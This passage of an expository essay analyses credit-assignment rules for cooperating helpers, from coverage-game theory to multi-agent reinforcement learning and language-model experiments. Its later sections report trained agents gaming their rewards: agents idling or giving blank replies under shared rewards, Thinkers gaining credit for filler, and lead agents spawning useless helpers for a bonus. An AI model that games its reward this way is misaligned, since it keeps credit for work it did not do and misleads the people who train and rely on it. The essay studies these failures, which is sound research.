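We could try to remove the temptation by assigning credit with Sempere's model, in which a helper's credit rises only when the total does. In the roadside game, A and B would each get 5 if anyone delivers and 0 if nobody does. A would have no reason to duplicate B's trip, but it would get 5 for staying at home while B went, just as DFID got credit for nets it never bought. The model is a better guide to choice than the version with fixed plans, but a worse record of who helped. It also weakens the incentive to go, because a lone trip worth 10 raises the helper's credit by only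 5, or by 10/n in a group of n.

Ord's proposal has a different drawback. If we treat A's trip as settled once B knows about it, A gets 10 and B gets 0, and B stays home. But A now has a reason to announce its trip before B can, even if B is nearer and could go more cheaply. Deciding by the difference can also reward secrecy. Sempere discusses a donor who told GiveWell in 2014 that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity for which GiveWell had a $6 million target. The donor wanted SCI to have more than that. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that its other donors give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would end up with about $6 million. If the donor had said nothing, SCI would have had about $7 million.

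The compromise works better if someone else decides who goes. Suppose a dispatcher chooses helpers by the expected difference each would make, and only those chosen share the credit. If each trip has a 60 per cent chance of success, the dispatcher sends both A and B, and each expects a credit of 4.2, which is more than the cost of 2. If each trip has a 90 per cent chance, the dispatcher sends only A. B could have expected a credit of 4.95 if everyone who went shared it, but under this rule B gets no credit for going without being sent.

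## Choosing among several needs

Without a dispatcher, helpers have to divide themselves among the people who need them, and how they are rewarded affects how well they do it. Suppose a driver and a cyclist are stranded in opposite directions, so one trip can reach only one of them. Meeting the driver's need is worth 10 and meeting the cyclist's is worth 4. Two helpers, A and B, can each go to either person, every trip succeeds, and trips cost nothing. In the best outcome, one helper goes to each person, for a total value of 14.

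If helpers at the same need split its value equally, as the Shapley value implies, both help the driver and receive 5 each, like the two donors who would not leave the project worth 10. Even if they started out separately, the cyclist's helper would leave to get half of the 10. The only equilibrium is therefore worth 10, and nobody helps the cyclist.

Under counterfactual rewards, A and B both earn 0 if they both go to the driver. Whichever of them switches to the cyclist earns 4, and the one who stays then earns 10. Neither gains by moving again, so they stay there and the total is 14. In the games with one need, a surplus helper earning 0 had no alternative but to go home, but here that helper has a reason to help someone else.

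### Helpers with no reason to move

Counterfactual rewards can also leave helpers in the wrong places. Suppose one driver is stranded on the north road and another on the south road, and helping each is worth 1. A can take either road, but B can only go north or stay home. If A goes north, B earns 0 whatever it does. If B stays home, A earns 1 on either road, so neither has a reason to switch. The total can therefore stay at 1, although it would be 2 if A went south and B went north.

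The problem doesn't depend on A being indifferent. If the southern need is worth 0.99, A prefers the north, and the total is 1 when it could have been 1.99.

Splitting the value equally among helpers solves this problem. B goes north for half of the value, which cuts A's reward to 0.5, so A moves south to earn 1. B's trip was redundant when B made it, but it was useful because it led A to help in the south. The counterfactual reward leaves out this benefit because it holds A's position fixed. If the baseline let A react, B would receive 1.

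### Coverage games and pay rules

Both examples are coverage games, in which each need has a value and each helper chooses one of the needs it can reach. The total is the value of all the needs that at least one helper has chosen, so a second helper at the same need adds nothing. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) is motivated by applications such as drones that watch the edge of a wildfire, each deciding where to fly with little information about the others.

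They judge a reward scheme by two ratios, each comparing an equilibrium's value with the best achievable value. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best. Higher is better for both, despite the word "price". On the north and south roads, counterfactual pay has a price of anarchy of 1/2 and a price of stability of 1. With the driver and the cyclist, equal shares produce only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 10/14, or 71 per cent.

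The designer must choose a scheme before knowing what the needs are or who can reach them, so a scheme's guarantee is its lowest ratio across all possible coverage games.

In these schemes, each of the k helpers who choose a need worth v receives v × f(k), where f(k) is a fraction that the designer sets in advance. A lone helper receives the full value, so f(1) = 1. Counterfactual pay sets f(k) = 0 for two or more helpers, and equal sharing sets f(k) = 1/k. A helper can work out its pay knowing only the value of each need within its reach and the number of helpers at each.

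### Why counterfactual pay guarantees half

Under counterfactual rewards, the best allocation is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, among rules where f(k) never increases with the number of helpers k, no other rule guarantees this.

The price of anarchy is 1/2, and comparing any equilibrium with the best allocation shows why it can't be lower. For each need that the best allocation meets but the equilibrium doesn't, the helper assigned to it in the best allocation could switch to it and receive its full value as a reward. That helper doesn't switch, so its current reward must be at least as large. The missed needs are therefore worth no more than the helpers' total reward, which can't exceed the value of the needs they are meeting. So the best allocation is worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

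The same argument shows that equal shares guarantee at least half of the best possible total. Rewarding every helper with the whole total produces the same equilibria as counterfactual rewards, so it doesn't improve on them.

*Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2012) extends the result to people who divide their effort among projects and share what they produce. If extra effort brings diminishing returns and each person receives at least their marginal contribution, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value.

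There is no such minimum when people's efforts complement each other. If the agents with the drum and the tool both stay home, neither gains by going alone, so staying home is an equilibrium with a total value of 0. Bachrach and colleagues therefore also consider outcomes in which no group would gain by changing its choices together. Even these outcomes can be poor. If a project needs k people and they divide its value, someone receives at most 1/k of it and will leave for a solo project worth slightly more. In the drum case, an agent with a share of 5 would leave for a job worth 5.01, and the total would fall from 10 to 5.01. Counterfactual rewards would keep both agents, but the rewards would total 20 for a project worth 10.

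### The trade-off between the worst and best equilibrium

A small payment to redundant helpers can free A to go south, so a designer might hope to improve on one half by making f(2) positive. But a larger payment also makes helpers more likely to crowd together, as they did at the driver.

To see both effects, suppose that at most two helpers can reach any one need. The designer then chooses only one number, x = f(2). Now suppose two helpers are at a need worth 1, and each could instead go alone to another need worth slightly less than x. Both stay, so the total is 1 when it could have been almost 1 + x. This is the only equilibrium, so neither ratio can be guaranteed to exceed 1/(1 + x).

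If x is small, helpers fail to displace one another. Suppose A is meeting a need worth 1 in the north, and another need worth 1 in the south is unmet. B would add x by joining A, but already adds x by meeting a different need alone. B therefore has no reason to move, and the total is 1 + x instead of the 2 they could reach with B in the north and A in the south. The loss gets worse if we add a third helper who could share B's need but already has one worth x², then a fourth with one worth x³, and so on. As the chain lengthens, the ratio of the actual total to the best possible total falls toward 1/(2 − x).

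The price of anarchy is the lower of these two limits, and the price of stability is 1/(1 + x).

| x, the fraction each of two helpers receives | Worst equilibrium guarantees | Best equilibrium guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counterfactual pay) | 50% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 57% | 80% |
| 1/2 (equal shares) | 67% | 67% |

Raising x above 1/2 makes both guarantees worse. Below that, every gain for the worst equilibrium reduces what the best one can guarantee.

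Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for groups of any size. If a rule of this form guarantees more than half the value of the best allocation even in the worst equilibrium, then in some games even the best equilibrium falls short of the best allocation.

Equal shares no longer give the best worst-case guarantee in larger groups. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) report in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* that the guarantee from equal shares falls back towards one half of the best value as the number of helpers grows. In 2009, the computer scientist Martin Gairing found the best rule, which guarantees 1 − 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 63 per cent, of the best value.

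The constant comes from the same two effects. Write the guarantee as 1/(1 + c). To avoid the losses from helpers who fail to displace one another, the fractions must satisfy f(j + 1) ≥ j × f(j) − c for every j. Starting from f(1) = 1, this requires f(2) ≥ 1 − c, then f(3) ≥ 2 − 3c, then f(4) ≥ 6 − 10c. If c is too small, these minimum payments grow without limit and encourage more and more crowding. They stay under control only if c is at least

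1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …) = 1/(e − 1) ≈ 0.582

The best possible guarantee is therefore 1/1.582, or about 63 per cent. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, a central planner who could direct every helper would have no fast method with a better guarantee, unless the computer science conjecture that P is not equal to NP is false.

The price of stability under Gairing's rule is also 63 per cent. A designer can choose a rule in between, for example by giving each of two helpers a third of the need's value and giving nothing if there are three or more. The formulas of Ramaswamy and colleagues then give 60 per cent for the worst equilibrium and 75 per cent for the best. The next table compares the rules and lists their guarantees for large groups.

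| Rule | f(2), f(3), f(4) | Driver and cyclist (best is 14) | North and south (best is 2) | Worst equilibrium guarantees | Best equilibrium guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pay | 0, 0, 0 | 14 | 1 or 2 | 50% | 100% |
| A third each, for pairs only | 0.333, 0, 0 | 14 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule | 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 | 10 | 2 | 63% | 63% |
| Equal shares | 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

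Gairing's rule fails with the driver and the cyclist because two helpers who both help the driver earn 4.18 each, slightly more than the 4 available elsewhere. The compromise rule gives the right result in both examples. Switching from the compromise to Gairing's rule raises the worst-case guarantee by 3 percentage points but lowers the best-case guarantee by 12, which seems a poor trade unless only the worst case matters.

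### One more piece of information

The trade-off applies to helpers who know only about the needs they can reach. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that it disappears if each helper also learns the value of one other need.

To find that need, we look for chains of replacements. B could take over from A in the north, which would free A to go south, where nobody has gone. More generally, a helper could replace a second, who could replace a third, and so on until the last one is free to meet an unmet need. The helper learns the value of the best unmet need that it could either meet itself or free another helper to meet through such a chain. If this value is higher than that of the best need it could meet without duplicating anyone, its reward follows Gairing's rule. Otherwise, it receives the counterfactual reward.

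The combined rule gets both examples right. On the north and south roads, suppose A is in the north and B is at home. B can't directly reach any need that A isn't already meeting, but a chain through A reaches the southern need, worth 1, so Gairing's rule rewards B for going north. A still receives the counterfactual reward, which falls to 0 when B arrives, so A moves south. When both helpers are at the driver, each can reach the cyclist directly, so both keep the counterfactual reward and one of them moves.

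It guarantees 63 per cent in the worst equilibrium while keeping the best allocation an equilibrium. The best allocation remains an equilibrium because no chain can reach a more valuable unmet need from it. If one could, the helpers could raise the total by carrying out the replacements, so the allocation would not be the best. All the helpers therefore receive counterfactual pay, and none gains by leaving.

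Ramaswamy and colleagues call this extra information minimal and easy to obtain. That may be optimistic, because a chain can run through many helpers, and the value at its end changes whenever one of them moves. Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether less information would be enough.

### Credit and the choice of research problems

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide what to work on. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, model researchers who choose projects to earn credit. Projects differ in importance and difficulty, and researchers who succeed at the same project share its credit. The most natural scheme makes a project's credit proportional to its importance and splits it equally, but researchers then generally choose a worse mix of projects than the community could have had.

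Two supposed faults in how science awards credit can correct this. One is that some questions earn more credit than their importance deserves. If helping the cyclist is worth 4 but earns 6 in credit, a helper who would earn 5 for helping the driver helps the cyclist instead, and the total value of the help rises from 10 to 14.

The other supposed fault is that famous researchers receive too large a share of the credit for similar work, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Suppose A gets two-thirds of the credit whenever A and B help the same person. B would then earn 3.33 for helping the driver alongside A, so B prefers the cyclist, and the total is again 14. Kleinberg and Oren prove that dividing credit by suitably unequal weights can lead a community of credit-seeking researchers to the best outcome. In their proof, each researcher's weight is a tiny fraction of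 the one before, so anyone who joins a more eminent colleague can expect to earn little more than they add to that colleague's chance of success. For everyone but the most eminent, this resembles counterfactual rewards, but the credit still adds up to the value of the successful projects.

This proof assumes that the researchers are equally able and can work on any project. Unequal weights can fail if B can reach only the driver. If A has the larger weight, A earns at least 6.67 by helping the driver and stays there. B can add nothing, so the total is 10. If B has the larger weight, A would earn only 3.33 by sharing credit for the driver, so A goes to the cyclist and the total is 14. The weights therefore help only if they favour the right person, and weights based on fame may not. Kleinberg and Oren's result shows that unequal credit can be useful, but not that any actual inequality in science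 is efficient or fair.

### Helpers who cannot see one another

The reward rules assume that helpers can see how many others have chosen each need. A blind helper can't see this, perhaps because its radio has failed, so it acts as if nobody else were there.

Suppose four helpers can all reach a need worth 1. Three of them are blind, and each could instead meet a separate need worth 0.99. The fourth can see the others but can't reach any other need. Each blind helper goes to the need worth 1, so the total is 1 when it could have been 3.97. Changing f(2) or f(3) makes no difference, because a blind helper always expects the full reward for working alone.

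With κ blind helpers, the same construction limits every such rule to a guarantee of 1/(1 + κ), as long as at least one helper can see. Counterfactual rewards already achieve this limit. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, give the guarantee for these rewards as the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n, where n is the number of helpers. They also computed the best possible guarantee for 15 helpers, and counterfactual rewards matched it whenever at least one was blind. With a single blind helper, the best possible guarantee falls to one half, so Gairing's rule loses its advantage.

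Being optimal in this sense may not mean much. With 14 blind helpers out of 15, the best possible guarantee is 1/15.

Singh and colleagues also tested unexpected loss of contact between agents in a problem where additional agents at the same resource still add some value. If the designer keeps the rule that was best when no agent had lost contact, its guarantee stays close to the best one available after the failure. A designer who doesn't know which agents will lose contact may therefore not need to plan for each possibility.

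### What the worst case leaves out

The guarantees reflect the worst cases, and most games may turn out much better. Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets and hit the chosen one 80 per cent of the time. For each problem, they compared the worst equilibrium with the best allocation.

| Rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio in 100,000 problems |
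|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pay | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal shares | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Best rule for this kind of problem | 68.8% | 80.2% |

All three rules did much better than their guarantees, and the gap between the first and last narrowed from 13 points to 9. Counterfactual rewards still came last, but this comparison leaves out their main advantage, which is that the best allocation is always an equilibrium. How much this matters depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some learning methods lead agents to the best one. With such a method, a designer has little reason to accept a worse best equilibrium in order to improve the worst one.

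The ratios also leave out the cost of helping. Suppose there is only one need, worth 10, and a trip again costs 2. Under Gairing's rule, two helpers get 4.18 each and three get 2.54 each, so if three are available, all three go. In a coverage game, this counts as a perfect outcome because the need is met, but the value after costs is 4, compared with 8 if only one had gone.

The ratios also don't show who goes without help. When both helpers choose the driver, they achieve 71 per cent of the best value, more than any of the pay rules guarantees in its worst equilibrium. But if they both choose the driver every time, the cyclist never gets help.

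Very bad outcomes can also depend on a coincidence in the needs' values. In the example with three blind helpers, raising each of the separate needs from 0.99 to 1 would make the best allocation an equilibrium. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, show that under counterfactual pay, an equilibrium can be very poor only if a small increase in the needs' values would make the best allocation an equilibrium. They define a game's distance, D, as the smallest total increase that would do this, with the most valuable need set at 1. If κ helpers are blind, every equilibrium achieves at least 1/(κ + 1 − D) of the best value or one half of it, whichever is lower. With ten blind helpers, the guarantee is 1/11 when D is 0 and 1/6 when D is 5.

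A small change in the values doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, though, so the agents still need a way out of it. Seaton and Brown simulated agents that usually chose their best option but sometimes chose another. With almost no randomness, the group achieved about 9 per cent of the best value on average. With a moderate amount, blind agents sometimes left the crowded need, and the average rose to about 46 per cent. With too much, the agents often chose options worth nothing, and the average fell.

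## What happens when learning agents are trained on counterfactual credit

Counterfactual and shared rewards have the same equilibria, so switching from shared to counterfactual rewards shouldn't change which outcomes are stable. It could change how quickly agents learn and which stable outcome they reach, because an agent's reward no longer depends on everything its teammates do. Early tests used simulated rovers and air traffic. In 2007, as Moghaddasi recounts, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino computed the rewards by running their air-traffic simulator once more for each agent. Newer experiments make the same comparison with neural networks and language models, and some include agents like A and B, who get zero reward for useful work because a teammate did it too.

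### Two crews on the same burning cell

In Moghaddasi's simulator, FLARE, a fire spreads over a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft have up to 100 steps to contain it. At each step, every agent chooses a move and a treatment, such as wetting a cell or clearing its fuel. All eight agents use the same neural network. Each sees the map around it but not its teammates' positions, so it can't just look for a cell that nobody else is treating.

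Moghaddasi trained agents on four rewards, with eight runs for each, and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score is the average burning time per cell, up to a cap, so lower is better.

| Training signal | Reward when two agents give a cell the same treatment | Burn score | Burn score in a later round of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's result for both | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells near the fire | Full pay for both | 24.7% | 25.0% |
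| Exact difference reward | 0 for both | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Credit from a learned critic | Whatever the critic predicts | 27.0% | 27.3% |

The difference reward beat both the shared reward and the local reward on all eight random seeds, and its average margin over the local reward was 3.9 points. When Moghaddasi made ground crews refill their water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground, the ranking stayed the same, with the difference reward best at 11.3 per cent, followed by the local reward at 17.5 and the shared reward at 21.2.

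The local reward and the difference reward both score each agent individually, but the local reward gives full credit for duplicated work, while the difference reward gives none. The team still learned to fight fires when redundant agents received no credit, and it did better than when they received full credit.

But the local reward also rewards agents for treating a cell near the fire when this prevents no burning. Some of the 3.9 points may come from removing that reward rather than the reward for overlapping treatments. Separating the two effects would require rewarding each agent for the burning its treatment would have prevented with no teammates present. Two crews treating the same cell would then both receive the full reward, but a useless treatment would receive nothing.

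A lower burn score doesn't prove that the agents duplicated less, either. The closest we have to a count of duplicated treatments comes from a check of the replay method, which used agents trained on the difference reward under earlier rules. Of the 195 treatments sampled, 15 (about 8 per cent) were still redundant, meaning that removing any one of them left the combined treatment of the map unchanged. Presumably teammates had covered the same cells. We can't tell whether this is an improvement without a matching count for agents trained on the shared reward.

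Moghaddasi also tested agents on several needs at once, by giving three fires to agents that had trained on one. Agents trained on the difference reward still did better than the other learners, but a scripted rule that could see the whole fire and every agent's position did better than all the learners.

### Critics that miss the zero

FLARE's exact differences depend on replaying each step with the same random events. When Moghaddasi let the events differ between the replays with and without a treatment, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and 47 per cent of the values were negative, even though a treatment can never increase burning.

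Designers who can't replay events often rely on a learned critic, as COMA does. In FLARE, agents trained on a critic's credit did no better than agents trained on the shared reward. In four of the eight runs, the critic-trained agents' action scores became so extreme that training could no longer change them. Without the limit that caused this, new critic-trained agents did worse than the shared-reward agents in all eight pairs.

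Moghaddasi compared four of the critics with replays. The critics predicted the team's results well, accounting for 91 to 95 per cent of the variation, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Assigning zero credit to every action would have been more accurate. The larger multiples come from checks with more replays. The smaller ones probably understate the error, because noise in the replays makes the true credit look bigger than it is.

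A critic that predicts outcomes well can still estimate credit this badly, because credit is often a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a critic predicts 10.1 with A's delivery and 9.9 without it, when the outcome is worth 10 either way. Each prediction is only 1 per cent off, but A's credit is 0.2 when it should be 0. The critics were also trained only on the result of the action an agent took, and had to estimate the results of the other 19.

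The critics did badly on the cases that matter here. Moghaddasi examined 64 cases for each critic. In 19 to 47 of them, none of the agent's 20 actions changed the result in any of 16 replays, yet the critic still gave them credit. Most of these moments came late in a fire, and far fewer cases were like this earlier on. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though their abilities are very different.

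The inflated credit may not be what spoiled the training, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. How a critic ranks an agent's actions matters more, and the replays were too noisy to show whether the ranking was right.

### A Thinker the Solver doesn't need

The world without a helper is easier to construct with language models, because a designer can leave out the helper's message and ask for the answer again. Li and colleagues did this with their Thinker and Solver. They trained pairs of models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on 500 similar problems (MATH500) and several other sets.

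A Thinker can receive a large shared reward without helping. After training, one of the Solvers could answer 76 per cent of MATH500 problems correctly on its own, so a Thinker that wrote only filler would still receive the shared reward for those answers, but no counterfactual reward.

The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Li and colleagues replaced the shared reward with the counterfactual one. All these runs used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem.

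| Model used for both roles | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | +1.0 | +15.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.6 | +10.0 | +0.8 | +3.7 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +2.2 | −12.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +1.4 | +10.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 | −6.7 |

The MATH500 gains of 1 to 2.2 points are 5 to 11 more correct answers out of 500. All four are positive, but each compares one training run with one other. Each AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so the drop of 12.5 points is only five problems. With a second training algorithm, GSPO, MATH500 scores changed by +1.4 points for one model, −2.6 for another and −0.2 for a pair that combined two different models. The counterfactual runs also used more computation because the Solver had to attempt each problem again without help,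 and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward runs the same amount.

The way GRPO uses rewards also weakens the argument for zero credit. GRPO samples four attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all four succeed, the shared reward reinforces none of them, so a Thinker gains nothing from filler on problems that the Solver always gets right. A counterfactual reward of 0 isn't neutral after this averaging either, because it discourages a text if the other attempts earned 1 and encourages it if they earned −1.

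Filler can still gain by luck on problems that the Solver only sometimes gets right. Subtracting the solo score doesn't remove this luck, because the solo attempt is a separate try with luck of its own. Suppose the pair succeeds in all four attempts, and the Solver fails one of its four solo attempts. The Thinker's credits are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, and training reinforces whichever text was matched with the failure. These accidents average out over many problems, but they add noise to the Thinker's reward. Li and colleagues argue that subtraction can reduce noise, but they compare it with a raw shared reward, and GRPO already subtracts an average from that.

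The gains may therefore have another source. Li and colleagues also changed the Solver's reward, to a mixture of the pair's score and the Solver's own solo score. When they removed the trained Thinkers at test time, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points in the three pairs they tested. These Thinkers were of some use, but without the same test on pairs trained with the shared reward, we don't know whether counterfactual credit made them contribute more.

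### Agents that stop contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed idling more directly. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a maths problem and both learn from whether the final answer is right. After training, the reasoning agent often gave a blank reply or summarised what the planning agent had written. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0 per cent before training and 74.4 per cent after. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6, and Zhang and colleagues' full remedy raised it to 78.4.

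They found that the idling came partly from the training algorithm, which divided the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns. Each turn in a two-turn success therefore had a weight of one half, compared with one quarter in a four-turn success, so training favoured short conversations. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the idling without ending it, so the shared reward may also have played a part. Training on a shared reward doesn't always lower accuracy, though. Li and colleagues used a version of ReMA as their shared-reward baseline, and on MATH500 it beat the untrained pair for all four models.

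Part of the remedy is a reward for influence, which Zhang and colleagues estimate by hiding a message and measuring how much this changes the probability of the next one. Influence in this sense differs from a counterfactual contribution because a message can change what the other agent writes without changing whether the answer is right. Similarly, A's five litres change how much water is in the can but not whether the driver has enough. A reward for influence could therefore encourage a redundant agent to keep sending messages.

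Rewarding activity can also produce useless helpers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure. It also describes lead agents that earn a bonus for running several helpers at once. Some of these lead agents learn to create helpers that do no useful work, which is similar to the crowding under Shapley rewards.

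An agent that stops contributing may be doing the right thing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models play a game in which a group must fill a common pool to a target. Playing with five generous partners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped once the pool reached the target, when any further contribution would have been redundant. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start and left more for the others to do. All three gave less than an equal share, so counting contributions alone would not distinguish avoiding waste from free-riding. The models were not trained on credit from the game, so their behaviour can't show what a counterfactual reward would teach them.

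*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) proposes a reward under which every agent in a sequence of language models contributes in equilibrium. The proof assumes that each agent's contribution score is positive, which excludes any agent that does nothing.

### Credit under Shapley's name

In theory, agents paid by the Shapley value make too many trips. Several recent systems are described as using Shapley credit, but most calculate something else, so they don't test this prediction.

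*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that divides a question among workers, which then search for information with tools. The paper gives the full Shapley formula but does not use it because it requires too much computation. Instead, each worker's credit is the score of the final answer minus the score with that worker's part masked, which is the ordinary counterfactual contribution. Two workers that find the same fact therefore earn no credit for it, although every agent also receives a shared reward for a correct answer and another for using its tools properly.

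The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. If the planner sends one worker for a fact that the answer needs, that worker's credit is 1, and so is the average. If it sends two workers for the same fact, both credits and the average are 0. Like the dispatcher in the road case, the planner decides how many helpers to send, and this part of its reward gives it a reason not to send a spare. It would have the same reason even when workers sometimes fail and a spare is worth having, because the reward depends only on what happened in each attempt.

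The system averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar system that gives all its agents the same reward for a correct answer. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, and the two systems scored almost the same on another. The proportion of workers that made the answer worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. Training combined three kinds of reward, so it is unclear from the overall score how much the counterfactual part contributed.

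Zhang and colleagues' measure of influence averages over messages with similar meanings, not over groups of agents, though they call it "Shapley-inspired". In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), language models use Shapley values to bargain over payments. Turning Shapley shares into training signals for teams of language models is an open challenge, according to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025).

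Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, do train on estimates of real Shapley values, but they divide the credit among the successive actions of a single agent. They prove that the best policy under the original reward is also best under theirs. The crowding seen on the road can't arise here, because one agent collects all the shares and can't gain by moving credit between its actions.

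### Faster learning and its price

In the sequential teams that Deshmukh and colleagues study, individual credit helps more as the team grows. They used simulated choice problems and gave every method the same number of reward evaluations. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible. With two agents, the shared reward had slightly lower regret than their individual-credit method (0.116 versus 0.125). With ten agents, their method had lower regret (0.102 versus 0.125). We would expect this if shared rewards work less well because of noise from teammates, since two agents produce much less noise than ten.

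Exact replay had the most regret at every team size, between 0.244 and 0.273. It uses much of its budget to evaluate imagined outcomes, which leaves fewer chances to learn from real ones. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by fitting a simple model of the reward to outcomes already observed. Moghaddasi instead allowed every method the same number of real steps and did not count the difference reward's replays. FLARE therefore shows what exact credit can do when simulation takes little compute. *Look Back* (2026) does count imagined outcomes, and by its count a difference reward for a team of 60 needs 61 evaluations per episode.

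Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four language models to write programs in sequence, from a plan to the finished code. Reward averaged over training was 0.948 with their method and 0.867 with the shared reward, and one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 per cent of the gain. In 22 of 30 runs, both methods reached the same final reward, as the equivalence of incentives would suggest, though theirs sometimes reached it sooner. FLARE's gap, by contrast, remained when training ended. Longer training might have closed it, or the shared-reward agents might have settled into a worse equilibrium.

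*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) aims to reduce duplicated effort. When each agent is rewarded for finding something new to itself, several agents may explore the same ground. The paper instead proposes rewarding each agent for what it adds to the whole team's exploration. It reports faster learning on tasks where most combinations of actions earn no reward, especially tasks that need close coordination.

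Removing an agent can also put the rest of the team in a situation it never otherwise meets. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings. Leaving out one description gives the combining agent unfamiliar input, so the change in the score partly reflects how well that agent handles the missing description. The paper concludes that counterfactual rewards were unnecessary for this task because a simple shared reward worked well.

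### Predictions that still lack a test

These results support the prediction of faster learning, mainly for larger teams, and indirectly support the prediction of less duplication. None of the experiments was designed to test whether two redundant agents withdraw at once. FLARE comes close, because its eight agents share a network and every update changes them all at once. But a treatment has no penalty like the 2 deducted for a trip, so a crew that earns 0 loses nothing by continuing. Moghaddasi also doesn't report whether crews that overlapped on a cell later both left it.

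Agents in FLARE can obstruct a teammate. An aircraft can't drop water within one cell of a ground crew, so a crew can cancel a drop of up to nine cells by standing beside the target. If the crew then wets one burning cell, its reward for that step counts the burning it prevented but not the lost drop, because the replay removes only the crew's treatment and leaves the crew in place. In a check of 256 cases, Moghaddasi replaced an agent's whole action with staying still, and no teammate's treatment changed, so obstruction was probably rare. However, that check used the earlier rules, which exempted some aircraft actions from the restriction.

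Whether teams lose their spare helpers is also untested. An experimenter could train one team on each reward, disable an agent in each team without warning and compare how well the teams cope. Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from their trained pairs, but they had rewarded the Solver partly for succeeding alone, so its training encouraged it to remain a good backup. A team of firefighters that had learned never to overlap might do much worse after losing a member.

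In most of these tasks, the agents also work as a team, and the designer decides in advance what counts as success. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a burning cell has no preferences about which crew puts it out. But the stranded driver might want a lift more than water, or feel safer if two people came, so a second helper could be worth something to her even without bringing anything she lacked.
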